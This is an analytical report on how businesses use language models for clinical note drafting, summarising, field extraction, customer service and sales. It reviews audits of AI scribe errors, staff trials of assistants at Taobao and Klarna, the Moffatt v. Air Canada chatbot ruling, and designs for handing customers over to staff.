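The best-studied summarising tools in everyday work are AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the note. They assist clinicians, who read and sign each note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products to produce 565 notes. A model checked every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors. The researchers discarded those the model rated unimportant and gave the other 5,898 to two models from different developers, which were told to reject any they defensibly could. A third model settled disagreements. After this filtering, 618 possible errors remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them.

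The notes contained all three kinds of error. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but one note recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a clinician to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note recorded half the dose of paracetamol the clinician had prescribed. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis, for example giving the advice for gastroenteritis without naming the condition. Two products described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls.

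None of the products had access to a patient record, and they often invented a missing name, sex or date. Excluding errors in identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. A company's own tool would have a customer record to draw on, but it may still invent details for any field left empty.

The 31.3% depends heavily on the standard of review. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one on a sample of the notes, keeping the reviewing model and evidence the same, the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A supplier's error rate therefore means little unless the buyer knows how the supplier counted errors. NHS England requires organisations that adopt these tools to obtain such a rate but doesn't prescribe how to produce one.

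The standard also affects which errors are most common. Omissions make up 23% of the findings in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers, mainly because the strict panel rejected most of the possible omissions it reviewed. The share of notes with an omission is easier to compare, at 15.4% in this audit and 18% in a pilot where doctors assessed their own AI-drafted notes.

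The authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in buyers worrying about errors. They used none of their products in the audit and published their instructions and findings, but not the notes or the names of the scribes. In a blind check, a physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. However, the two also accepted all 13 rejected findings mixed in with these, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they saw.

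The audit doesn't show whether clinicians would have written better notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues checked the clinicians' own notes on 98 simulated consultations against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in the British set and 7.1 in the American one. They used a different standard here, so these numbers can't be compared with the 31.3%, but human notes are clearly not an error-free baseline.

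### How carefully people check

The safety of tools that assist people depends on how well those people check the output, and trials of office assistants suggest that this checking is patchy. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from Britain's Department for Business and Trade, describes a trial of Microsoft's assistant with 1,000 licences in late 2024. Participants who kept a diary recorded 1,424 uses, about 30% of which were summaries. Meetings were the most common use, with 234 entries. Participants reported hallucinations, and the way they checked the output varied by person and task.

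Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* describes a small observed test in which staff with the assistant summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it. The groups had only six and five people, and the department found no evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive. Participants' own impressions tend to be more favourable. In an Australian government trial, staff thought the same assistant cut the time for summarising and first drafts by 50% to 70%, according to the Digital Transformation Agency.

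There is little direct evidence on how many errors people catch in summaries. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. That is a catch rate of about 0.3 in the cost equation, well below the 0.7 in the worked example.

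### Why automatic checkers miss omissions

If people check summaries badly, a company might have a second model compare each one with its source. This works well for added or altered content but poorly for omissions. Fox and colleagues tested such checkers on 500 pairs of clinical notes, each pair consisting of a clean note and a version with one planted error. They measured paired discrimination, which is how often a checker scored the flawed note lower than the clean one, with ties counted as half. Guessing at random would get 0.5. Across eight designs, the checkers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

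Even those figures are better than a company could expect, because it has no clean version of each note to compare with. When notes were judged on their own, the best of the designs that gave a score caught 8.3% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the clean ones, barely better than flagging notes at random. Two designs that asked for a yes or no on completeness caught about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also flagged a third of the clean ones.

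The likely reason is that an invented allergy is a phrase in the note, which the checker can look for in the transcript, while a missing allergy leaves nothing to look up. The question "is anything missing?" covers everything anyone said in the consultation. Rewording the question, asking it eight times and having software optimise the prompt all failed to produce a usable checker. What helped was breaking the question up:

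1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the facts that matter, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second pass removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades how serious it would be to lose each fact.
3. For each remaining fact, a model answers a closed question, such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"
4. Software flags the note if any fact with the top grade is missing.

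The first step gives the checker a list of facts to look for, and hiding the note keeps the note's gaps out of the list. The list helps more when the checker answers separately for each fact. When the researchers gave an ordinary checker the list but asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the method, without steps 2 and 4 but with a separate answer for each fact, reached 0.79.

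The last step matters because a single omission changes the average only slightly. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a held-out test set, a cut-off based on that average caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. The rule in step 4 used the same answers and caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms.

On the full set of notes, the procedure caught 24.6% of omissions and 39.7% of the most serious ones, wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes, and cost 45 cents a note. A single long prompt that told a reasoning model to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9% of omissions, wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes, and cost about 5 cents a note. The procedure names the missing fact, whereas the single prompt returns only a score, so the reviewer has to find the problem.

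Both methods still miss most omissions. They almost always fail when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note, for example when an examination finding is left out of the examination section but mentioned in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. The step-by-step procedure caught none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt caught four. A reader may still find the fact by going through the whole note, but will miss it if they check only the section where it belongs. The procedure is also poor at spotting invented facts, because they aren't on the list, so a company would need an ordinary checker as well.

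The false alarm rates rose to 22% and 44% on real notes from the audit, because these leave out many more small things than the constructed notes did. With a new cut-off, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the others. If 154 notes in every 1,000 have an omission, as in the audit, the prompt would catch about 50 of them, miss 104 and wrongly flag 44 other notes. It is worth using as an extra check, but it can't replace a reader.

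Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test whether a meeting summary covers a fact by changing that fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measuring how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the summary. If the summary covers the fact, the probability should fall noticeably. On 80 pairs of summaries, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83 at separating complete summaries from incomplete ones, where 0.5 is chance. The best existing method they tried scored 0.64. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also shifts the probability, and adjusting for this lowered the scores of a simpler version to between 0.59 and 0.62. Someone must also still draw up a list of facts to test.

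### Extracting facts into fields

Extraction is the safer task in large part because it starts with the list. The newest figure on its accuracy is a by-product of the checker study. People scripted 30 consultations and listed the facts in each. A model then extracted facts from the transcripts without seeing those lists. In the 27 consultations whose extractions passed a review by other models, it recovered 646 of 650 facts, or 99.4%.

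Many forms can still contain an error at that rate. If a form has 20 fields and mistakes are independent, about one form in nine will have at least one. The figure also overstates how well extraction works in some respects. It excludes the three consultations that failed the review, and it measures whether the model found each fact, not what else the model may have listed. The transcripts were also clean text, whereas a business may have to process crumpled receipts and bad scans.

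Wrong values are harder to notice than empty fields. In the scribe audit, one note recorded a patient's HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, as 7.0% instead of about 7.7%. Another gave a temperature of 13.7°C. Ordinary software can reject that temperature as out of range, but 7.0% is a plausible HbA1c for someone with diabetes. The form should show the source passage beside each field so that a reviewer can catch that kind of error. Comparing the two takes seconds, so a company can have someone do it for the fields that matter, such as an amount used in a later calculation.

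It also helps to allow "not stated" as an answer. If the form requires a date for the burst pipe and the document doesn't give one, the model may make one up.

### Answering questions from company documents

Staff seem to value this use. In *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions compared users of Microsoft's assistant, which 3,549 staff had, with colleagues who didn't have it. It estimated an average saving of 19 minutes a day. The largest saving, 26 minutes, was on searching for information. These figures are based on people's own estimates, and many users had volunteered for the trial. The department didn't measure whether the information they found was right.

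An answer can go wrong in the search or in the writing. If the software retrieves the wrong edition of the policy terms, links to the source don't help, because the employee will see a wrong answer that the linked text supports. Summaries can also make the search worse. Liu and colleagues point out that some systems index documents by their summaries, so an exception that a summary leaves out becomes hard to find later, and people who ask about it won't know it was missed.

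Legal research tools are a good test of how much links to sources help, because lawyers need a source for everything. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues put over 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve cases and statutes before answering. Between 17% and 33% of the responses, depending on the tool, were wrong or cited a source that didn't support them. GPT-4 without retrieval did worse. The tests date from 2024 and the tools have changed since, but a citation that doesn't support the answer is still easy to miss. A lawyer who only confirms that the cited case exists won't notice the problem, and neither will a claims handler who doesn't open the link to the policy.

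A company that tests such a system should include questions that its documents don't answer, for which the system should report that it found nothing, and questions whose answer depends on an exception in a separate document. Employees are unlikely to spot a wrong answer to either kind by themselves.

### Deciding which summaries to check

How the reader will use a summary is a better guide to whether it needs checking than the length of the document or the quality of the prose, which are both poor guides.

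1. **Ask what happens if the summary leaves something out.** Someone who knows the work should name the worst plausible omission, such as an injury mentioned at the end of a claim letter, and what it would cost.

2. **Leave summaries unchecked if they only help people sort documents or get the gist.** A manager can skim summaries of ten meetings to choose the two worth following up, and an insurer can use them to send letters to the right team. The original has to stay within easy reach, and somebody has to read it before anything important happens. If a summary puts a letter in a pile that nobody ever opens, it has done more than sort.

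3. **Require links to the source if someone will repeat or act on particular facts.** This covers most answers to staff questions, briefings with figures in them, and the fields on a claim form. The reader should open the link for each fact they rely on, and treat a statement without a link as unsupported. Where the same facts matter every time, it is better to extract them into fields than to hope that a summary includes them.

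4. **Read the document if a missing fact could change the decision.** Refusing a claim, signing a contract and prescribing a drug all belong here. A summary can still help as a second reader. The claims handler reads the file first and then looks at the summary for anything they overlooked, so the model's omissions do no harm.

5. **Write down what counts as important.** In the checker study, two leading models that graded the importance of the same details agreed barely more often than chance. With written criteria, two graders agreed fairly well, though these were a different pair of models grading a larger set. "Summarise this letter" leaves that judgement to the model, while "always mention injuries, damage to other properties and threats of legal action" doesn't.

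To estimate how often its summaries leave things out, the insurer can then have a claims handler read a few dozen letters and list the important facts in each before checking the summary. The handler reads the letter first because someone who starts with the summary has only its contents in mind when they turn to the letter. If the summaries keep omitting the flooded flat, the insurer can add a field for damage to other properties.

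## Answering customer queries

Companies use language models either to suggest wording to service staff or to answer customers directly. A customer may act on a bad reply within minutes, whereas a bad summary of a letter usually stays inside the company, where someone can still check the original.

Researchers have tested model-suggested replies with thousands of customer service staff. Most published figures on models that answer customers directly come from companies that run or sell those models. This is unfortunate because companies expect the big savings to come from answering customers directly.

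### Suggested replies in technical support

The most cited study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 people who gave technical support by chat for a large business-software company. An AI assistant, which used a model from the GPT-3 family, followed each chat and suggested replies and technical documents. The company introduced it gradually, mostly in late 2020 and 2021, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with colleagues who did not yet have it.

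Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. (*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and many others quote 14%, the figure in the working paper.) Newer and less-skilled staff improved by around 30%. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant had learnt from the conversations of the company's best performers, and the researchers think it passed some of those workers' know-how on to newcomers. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't.

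Most of the increase in problems resolved per hour seems to have come from shorter chats. On average, customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved changed little.

### The Alibaba experiment

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger test that measured speed, satisfaction and resolution separately. It studied Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, where customers write in about returns, refunds, repairs and late deliveries. A chatbot answers first, choosing from a fixed list of solutions. If it fails, the customer can switch to a human agent in the same window.

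Alibaba built an assistant for customer service staff on its own Qwen language models. It shows them a description of the apparent problem and a proposed solution, neither of which the customer can see. Staff can send either one with one click, edit it first or ignore it. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba ran a trial with 5,940 service staff who had been in the job for less than a year. It randomly chose 2,895 of them to get the assistant, and the other 3,045 worked without it. The data cover about 2.56 million chats.

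| Outcome | Average | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.46 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Rated chats with a score of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

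Access to the assistant saved about three seconds on identifying the problem and about five seconds on the whole chat. Most of the time in a chat goes to steps the assistant doesn't speed up, such as contacting the seller or getting a solution approved.

Two of the six authors work at Alibaba, which might make a reader suspicious of good news. But the results are hardly an advertisement.

### Access and use

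The last two columns of the table measure different effects. The effect of access is the average result of giving people a tool, whether or not they use it. Ni and colleagues estimated it by comparing everyone who had the assistant with everyone who didn't, adjusting for each person's performance before the trial.

Many of the staff with access to the assistant hardly used it. Nearly 18% never sent a suggestion, while about 6% used one in every chat. Overall, staff used suggestions in 21.5% of chats, so the effect of access is an average over all chats, including the majority in which they used none.

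Comparing chats in which staff used a suggestion with chats in which they didn't would give a misleading estimate of the assistant's effect, because it would partly measure who was using the assistant and how busy they were. Staff with low ratings used suggestions more than others did, and everyone used them less when they had many chats open.

Random assignment gets around this problem. If the assistant makes no difference to staff who ignore it, the whole effect of access must come from the chats in which staff used it. Access raised use from zero to between a fifth and just over a quarter of chats, depending on the averaging method, and raised ratings by 0.042 points. Dividing 0.042 by 0.23, a share within that range, gives an effect of use of about 0.18 points. The researchers also checked the assumption behind this calculation and found no significant change among staff who had the assistant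 but never used it.

The effect of use is the average result among people who use a tool because they were given it. Here it describes a move from using suggestions in no chats to using them in all chats, which very few people did. A manager deciding whether to buy such a tool should budget with the effect of access, since that is what Alibaba got. The effect of use is about four times as large, which gives suppliers an incentive to quote it. It gives some idea of what higher take-up might bring, but it is probably optimistic, because staff may have skipped the suggestions in chats where the suggestions would have helped least.

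### Why satisfaction rose but repeat contacts didn't fall

Ni and colleagues attribute the difference between the satisfaction and resolution results to Alibaba's rules on what service staff may offer, which didn't change during the trial. The assistant helped staff understand the problem sooner and answer faster, but it couldn't approve a refund that the rules didn't allow.

Suppose a policyholder asks an insurer's chat service when the payment for their ceiling will arrive, and gets a quick, clear and friendly answer that the surveyor's report is still outstanding. They give the chat five stars, but write again later that week because the report still hasn't arrived and they haven't been paid.

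Customers rate a chat when it ends, before they can know whether a promised refund will arrive, and only about 15% of the chats got a rating. Repeat contact is a better measure than ratings of whether a problem is solved, because it covers every chat and depends on what customers do. It is still imperfect, since some customers come back even though staff did everything possible, and others give up and don't come back.

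The assistant also changed how customers behaved. When staff used its suggestions, customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often replied with a brief "yes". They may simply have had less to explain. But a customer who only confirms what someone else has written has fewer chances to give an insurer the information it needs, such as a mention of damage to the flat below or a photograph of the ceiling.

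### Why the best staff did worse

The effect of access differed greatly between weaker and stronger staff. Ni and colleagues ranked staff by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial and split them into fifths. Access raised the ratings of the bottom fifth by 0.81 points and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28. In the top fifth, the share of dissatisfied customers rose by 7 percentage points and repeat contacts within three days rose by 0.9 points. The top fifth were the best of a junior group, with about four months in the job on average, so the trial doesn't show how veterans would have fared.

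The researchers think the assistant disrupted how the best staff divided their attention. Service staff at Taobao handle two or three chats at once. When people in the top fifth used suggestions, they spent about 27% more time away in other chats and took 9% longer to reply. The delays came in the later stages of a chat, after the assistant had made its suggestions. Repeat contacts within ten minutes rose by 3.5 points, while later ones barely changed, which suggests that customers felt abandoned mid-conversation. The result for time away is only weakly significant, so this explanation is plausible but not established. The data do count against some alternatives, since the best staff didn't get noticeably worse suggestions and used them less than half as often as the bottom fifth did.

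These effects may be overstated. Ratings over four weeks partly reflect luck, so the bottom fifth's ratings would tend to rise and the top fifth's to fall even without an assistant. Comparison with control staff of the same rank should remove this drift. However, the estimated gain for the bottom fifth (0.81) is almost identical to the raw rise in its ratings (0.80), so either the control staff's ratings didn't drift or the estimate still includes some of the drift. The direction of the effects is easier to believe, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small loss of quality among the best staff.

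The trial also provides rare evidence of how well people filter a model's suggestions. Ni and colleagues compared the problem each suggestion implied with the category staff recorded at the end of the chat. The bottom fifth of staff used 40.4% of the suggestions that matched and 37.0% of those that didn't, while the top fifth used 19.7% and 15.5%. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, and staff may have corrected some suggestions before sending them. Even so, they used mismatched suggestions nearly as often as matching ones, so they probably caught few of the errors.

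A model from late 2026 would very likely write better suggestions than the 2024 one, but it would not change the refund rules or the number of open chats. A company introducing such an assistant should therefore start with its newest staff, let its best performers switch it off, and look at repeat contacts separately for each group.

### Klarna

The best-known case of a model answering customers itself is at Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). According to OpenAI, which supplied the model, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's service chats. OpenAI also reported that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, were as satisfied as with a person, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. It estimated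 that the assistant would improve Klarna's profit by $40 million that year.

The figure of 700 is believable as a measure of volume. It equals about 3,300 conversations per person a month, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour day. Alibaba's staff work at about that rate when busy, with nearly three chats open at once and each lasting under eight minutes. But the calculation doesn't measure whether customers got what they wanted. The profit estimate equals about $57,000 for each of the 700, so it may be their cost restated rather than a separate finding.

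The comparison of two minutes with 11 is probably not like for like, because the third of chats that the assistant didn't handle were probably the hard ones, which would leave easier queries in its average than in the old one. The 25% drop in repeat inquiries has the same problem, and without a baseline it could mean a fall from 40% to 30% or from 8% to 6%.

In November 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, raised the claim to the work of 853 full-time staff and $60 million saved, according to the Global Payroll Association's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Klarna's later figures mostly describe the whole company. Klarna reported that headcount had fallen 49% since the end of 2022 while revenue had grown 104%, and its results for early 2026 put revenue per employee at nearly $1.4 million. Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) credits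 "AI-enabled productivity gains" with helping to contain operating costs. These figures also reflect engineering, marketing and growth in lending, so readers cannot tell from them how well the assistant answers customers.

Outside evidence is much scarcer, and most of it is opinion. The analyst Kate Leggett told CX Dive that Klarna was almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment". She said customers complained of generic answers and the company had laid off people who knew its business well. Klarna maintains that satisfaction never dropped. CX Dive suggests both may be right, because an assistant can handle simple questions well and complicated ones badly, and an average over all chats would mostly reflect the simple ones.

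Klarna's behaviour may be better evidence than either side's statements. In mid-2025, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, Siemiatkowski said that people would provide a VIP service while AI handled the easy questions, and reports described Klarna recruiting service staff from among its own customers. The assistant's claimed workload kept growing afterwards. So Klarna decided that automation had gone too far for some customers but, contrary to some retellings, didn't abandon it.

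### What other companies have done with their staff

Klarna is unusual. The research firm Gartner surveyed 275 heads of customer service in July and August 2026, and only 21% had cut service staff because of AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). Those companies had cut an average of 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months. Averaged across all 275 companies, ignoring differences in size, that is a reduction of about 3.5%.

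There is little sign that cuts are accelerating. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) had put the share at 20% of 321 leaders, and the samples are too small to distinguish the two figures. More cuts may be coming, since Gartner (2026) reported in April that 31% had made AI-driven layoffs or planned to by early 2027. Companies are also shrinking service teams without layoffs. In the summer survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving service staff to other parts of the business. One dramatic exception is Salesforce, which sells AI for customer service. CX Dive reports that it went from about 9,000 support staff to about 5,000, according to its chief executive.

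In the same survey, 7% of leaders had rehired people after earlier staff cuts, and another 11% planned to. If all the companies that rehired had made their cuts because of AI, they would be a third of the companies that cut staff for that reason. Gartner's analysts blame companies that cut staff based on what they expected AI to do rather than what it had already done.

The savings have also disappointed. Just 4% of the leaders had achieved the return they expected from AI, according to Gibson's *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (2026). Unrealistic expectations may explain that low figure as much as the technology does. Gartner also makes money advising these leaders, and a widespread problem is good for that business. But the staffing figures are simple facts about the respondents' own departments, and the respondents had no obvious reason to understate them.

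### Liability for wrong answers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel.

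Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which broadly means that someone with a duty of care carelessly gives false information, and the person who reasonably relies on it loses money. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 Canadian in damages, the difference between the fares, plus interest and fees.

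Air Canada made two arguments that other companies might try. The first, as the tribunal understood it, was that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this remarkable and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. So linking to the source doesn't necessarily protect a company when its chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer, even though such a link helps an employee who opens it.

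The ruling doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. It was based on a lack of reasonable care, so a company that had tested its assistant thoroughly might have a better defence. The ruling also wasn't really about language models, since Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released. But its reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and a company would be unwise to expect a court to be more lenient because its system is more capable. A notice that the answers may be wrong might make it less reasonable for customers to rely on them, but a company has little reason to provide answers that it tells customers not to rely on.

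The sum was small, but a chatbot tends to repeat its errors. An employee who misremembers a policy may misinform a few dozen customers, while an assistant that retrieves an outdated page may give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks that question until somebody notices. In the cost equation, L is still the cost of one wrong reply, but a single fault can produce many wrong replies.

### Which queries suit which design

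Nobody seems to have run an experiment that compares types of query under both designs, so the table follows from the eight criteria.

| Query | What the right answer depends on | What a mistake does | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order or claim status | One current record | The customer asks again | Model answers |
| Policy question | The current terms, and sometimes the customer's own contract | The customer acts on a wrong answer | Model answers general questions, staff decide individual cases |
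| Refund | The order, the rules and sometimes a photograph | The company wrongly pays or wrongly refuses | Model collects the facts, software applies the rules, staff handle exceptions |
| Dispute | Contested facts, and authority to change a decision | The company loses the customer or faces a legal claim | Staff decide, model prepares the file |
| Distress | What the person needs now | Harm that money may not repair | Staff, immediately |

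Questions about order status are the best candidate. The answer is in a database, the assistant can look it up once it has confirmed who is asking, and a wrong answer usually does little harm. The company should still test the same query many times, since one success doesn't guarantee the next. These queries are harder to handle when the record is wrong. If the system shows a parcel as delivered but the customer doesn't have it, the query has become a dispute, and repeating the record won't help.

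**Policy questions**, like the one Air Canada's chatbot was answering, are harder than they look because customers mix questions about a document with requests for a decision. An assistant can answer "Do you cover burst pipes?" by quoting the clause, but "Will you pay for my ceiling?" requires a decision. The assistant has to separate the two, for example by explaining the general rule and passing the claim to a handler. Customers may also arrive with an answer from elsewhere. In a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, people were about three times as likely to use outside AI tools as a company's own chatbot to sort out a service problem (Gibson, 2026, *Customers prefer third-party GenAI that chatbots*). Service staff then have to correct a statement the company never made, which is easier if they can show the clause.

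**Refunds** are a large part of customer service for online shops. At Taobao, refunds and other after-sales problems with orders make up 56.5% of service chats. A model can find out what the customer bought, what went wrong and what they want. Fixed rules usually determine whether the customer is owed money, so ordinary software can handle that step. The company can approve small refunds automatically and send large or unusual ones to a person.

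In a dispute, the customer already knows the company's position and rejects it, so an assistant that explains it again, however politely, only makes things worse. The customer needs someone who can weigh conflicting accounts and change the decision. The model can save that person time by putting the letters, photographs and earlier replies in order.

**Distressed customers** are better served by a person, who can make an exception, call back the next day and take responsibility for what happens next. They include people whose homes are uninhabitable, widows closing an account and borrowers who hint at suicide. Models write sympathetic sentences easily, sometimes more easily than tired staff do, but a mistake with these customers can be irreversible.

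Queries also change type partway through a conversation. A policyholder who asks when a payment will arrive may mention two messages later that they are sleeping in their car. An assistant that sorts queries only at the start will still treat this as a question about payment dates.

### Handing over to a person

Customers care more about being able to reach a person than about the quality of the assistant. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports a Gartner survey in which half of customers said that generative AI made dealing with companies easier, but 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person.

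An assistant should hand over the conversation when:

- the customer asks for a person, in whatever words
- the customer repeats a question or says that the answer is wrong
- retrieval finds nothing relevant, or finds passages that contradict each other
- the request needs something that the assistant isn't allowed to do, such as approving a large payment
- the assistant can't confirm who the customer is
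- the message mentions an injury, a death, legal action or someone in danger

Instructing the model to hand a query to a person when it is unsure isn't enough, because models often write wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Ordinary software can enforce payment limits, count repeated questions and offer a button that always leads to a person. Recognising distress needs a model, because few people express it in predictable keywords. The company should set that trigger to err on the side of handing over, since a needless hand-over takes a few minutes of somebody's time and a missed one may do far more harm.

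A good hand-over saves the customer from starting again. The service staff should receive:

- the customer's identity and whether the assistant has confirmed it
- the request in the customer's own words
- the records that the assistant looked up and anything it changed
- anything it told the customer to expect
- the reason for the hand-over

The assistant's promises to the customer are the details companies most easily forget to pass on to staff. After *Moffatt*, a company may have to honour those promises, and staff who don't know about them will contradict them. Fixed fields help here, as they do in extraction, and staff should be able to open the full conversation with one click.

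Someone also has to be available to take over the conversation. If the assistant runs overnight when no staff are working, it should tell the customer when a person will reply and book the call, rather than leave them in an unattended queue.

The staff who take over will get a harder mix of work. Their chats will become longer and their ratings may fall, even if the staff perform as well as ever. A manager who compares this year's averages with last year's could easily conclude that the staff have got worse and the assistant better. A fair comparison uses the same types of query in both periods.

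### What a high contained rate can hide

Companies often judge an assistant by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a person. The rate is easy to calculate but doesn't measure whether customers got help. As an invented example, suppose the insurer's assistant has 1,000 conversations in a month.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The assistant handed over to a person | 250 |
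| The assistant solved the problem | 450 |
| The customer came back to the chat within a week | 120 |
| The customer telephoned or wrote instead | 80 |
| The customer gave up | 100 |

The contained rate is 75%, but the assistant solved only 45% of the problems. The insurer can find the 80 customers who changed channels by counting repeat contacts, but only if it connects its chat records with its telephone and email records. The count will still leave out the 100 who gave up, because they never contact the company again.

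The 100 customers who gave up count as savings in the insurer's accounts. Suppose a query costs $6 if staff answer it from the start, a conversation with the assistant costs 50 cents, and a customer who reaches staff after the assistant fails costs another $7. Staff would have cost $6,000 for all 1,000 queries. With the assistant, the insurer pays $500 for the conversations and $3,150 for the 450 customers who end up with staff, so it saves $2,350. Serving the 100 who gave up would have cost another $700, so nearly a third of the saving comes from not helping them. If the assistant also gives 20 more wrong answers than staff would have, and each costs $100, only $350 of the saving is left.

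Wrong answers are the hardest failures to detect. Moffatt got a clear but wrong reply and relied on it to buy a ticket. Most companies would have recorded that conversation as contained (handled without a human agent), probably as resolved, and perhaps with a good rating.

There are also incentives to inflate the contained rate. Hiding the button for reaching a person raises it at once, and so does counting a customer who stops replying as satisfied. A buyer whose contract charges for each "resolution" should therefore read how the contract defines one. Even in 2026, there are few independent measurements of the share of queries these assistants resolve, so a company has little to check a supplier's figure against. It also needs to know how often its own staff resolve queries, because people don't resolve everything either. At Taobao, 38% of chats with service staff led to another contact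 about the same problem within three days.

The insurer can look for customers who gave up by checking whether what they wanted ever happened. If someone asked how to submit photographs of a ceiling and no photographs arrived, the conversation probably failed. The insurer can also read conversations that ended right after an unanswered question or a request for a person, and call a few dozen customers a month whose conversations the system marked as contained.

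## Drafting, translation, search and programming

Most studies of language models at work cover one task at one company, so it is hard to tell whether differences in their results come from the task or the company. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by reporting seven randomised experiments at one online retailer, which sells to customers in more than 100 countries. The same technical team built all seven applications. Each experiment added a language model to a workflow for some customers (or, in one case, some products) and kept the retailer's usual practice for the rest.

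### Seven experiments at one retailer

The experiments ran between September 2023 and June 2024.

| Workflow | What the model replaced or added to | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | An automatic notice that no help was available | 44,614 customers | Sales up 16.3% |
| Search | Basic translation of the customer's search terms | 1.85 million customers | Sales up 2.9% |
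| Product descriptions | Human-written text, often very short or missing | 4.77 million customers | Sales up 2.1% |
| Marketing messages to phones | About 2,000 standard messages written by staff | 13.7 million customers | Sales up 1.6%, which could be chance |
| Titles of Google adverts | The sellers' own titles | 1.24 million products | Sales down 4.5%, which could be chance |
| Contesting chargebacks | Sellers, then a few outsourced workers who mostly used templates | About 30,000 customers | Success rate up 15% |
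| Translation of live chat | Service staff in the Philippines writing in English | About 200,000 customers | Satisfaction up 5.2% |

A chargeback is a payment that a bank takes back from a seller after the buyer complains. The figures for chargebacks and live chat are weaker evidence than the rest, because the retailer's own data team supplied them without significance tests and the researchers couldn't see the underlying data.

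In the search experiment, the retailer used a model to translate customers' queries into English, the language of its product information. The model replaced a system that translated only the words, and was also meant to infer what customers wanted. With the model, customers clicked on a slightly larger share of the products they saw. The retailer tested it in Arabic, Japanese and Polish because its existing translation worked badly in those languages, so the 2.9% increase probably overstates what it would gain in its main languages.

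The 1.6% result for marketing messages is an effect of access, since only about 40% of the customers in the test group got messages written by the model. If those customers were chosen at random, dividing 1.6% by 0.4 gives an effect of use of about 4%, but this estimate is just as uncertain as the first. The share of customers who bought something did rise by a statistically significant 3%, but so few people buy anything after such a message that this means one extra buyer for every 21,000 customers.

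### Why the baseline matters so much

The 16.3% compares a chatbot with no help at all. The retailer kept its human staff for problems after a purchase, so customers with a question beforehand normally got only the notice. But it also tested two other arrangements, and the paper's estimates imply the following average sales per customer:

| Who answered | Average sales |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.69 |
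| Service staff | $1.89 |
| Chatbot | $1.96 |
| Chatbot, with staff taking over unresolved questions | $2.11 |

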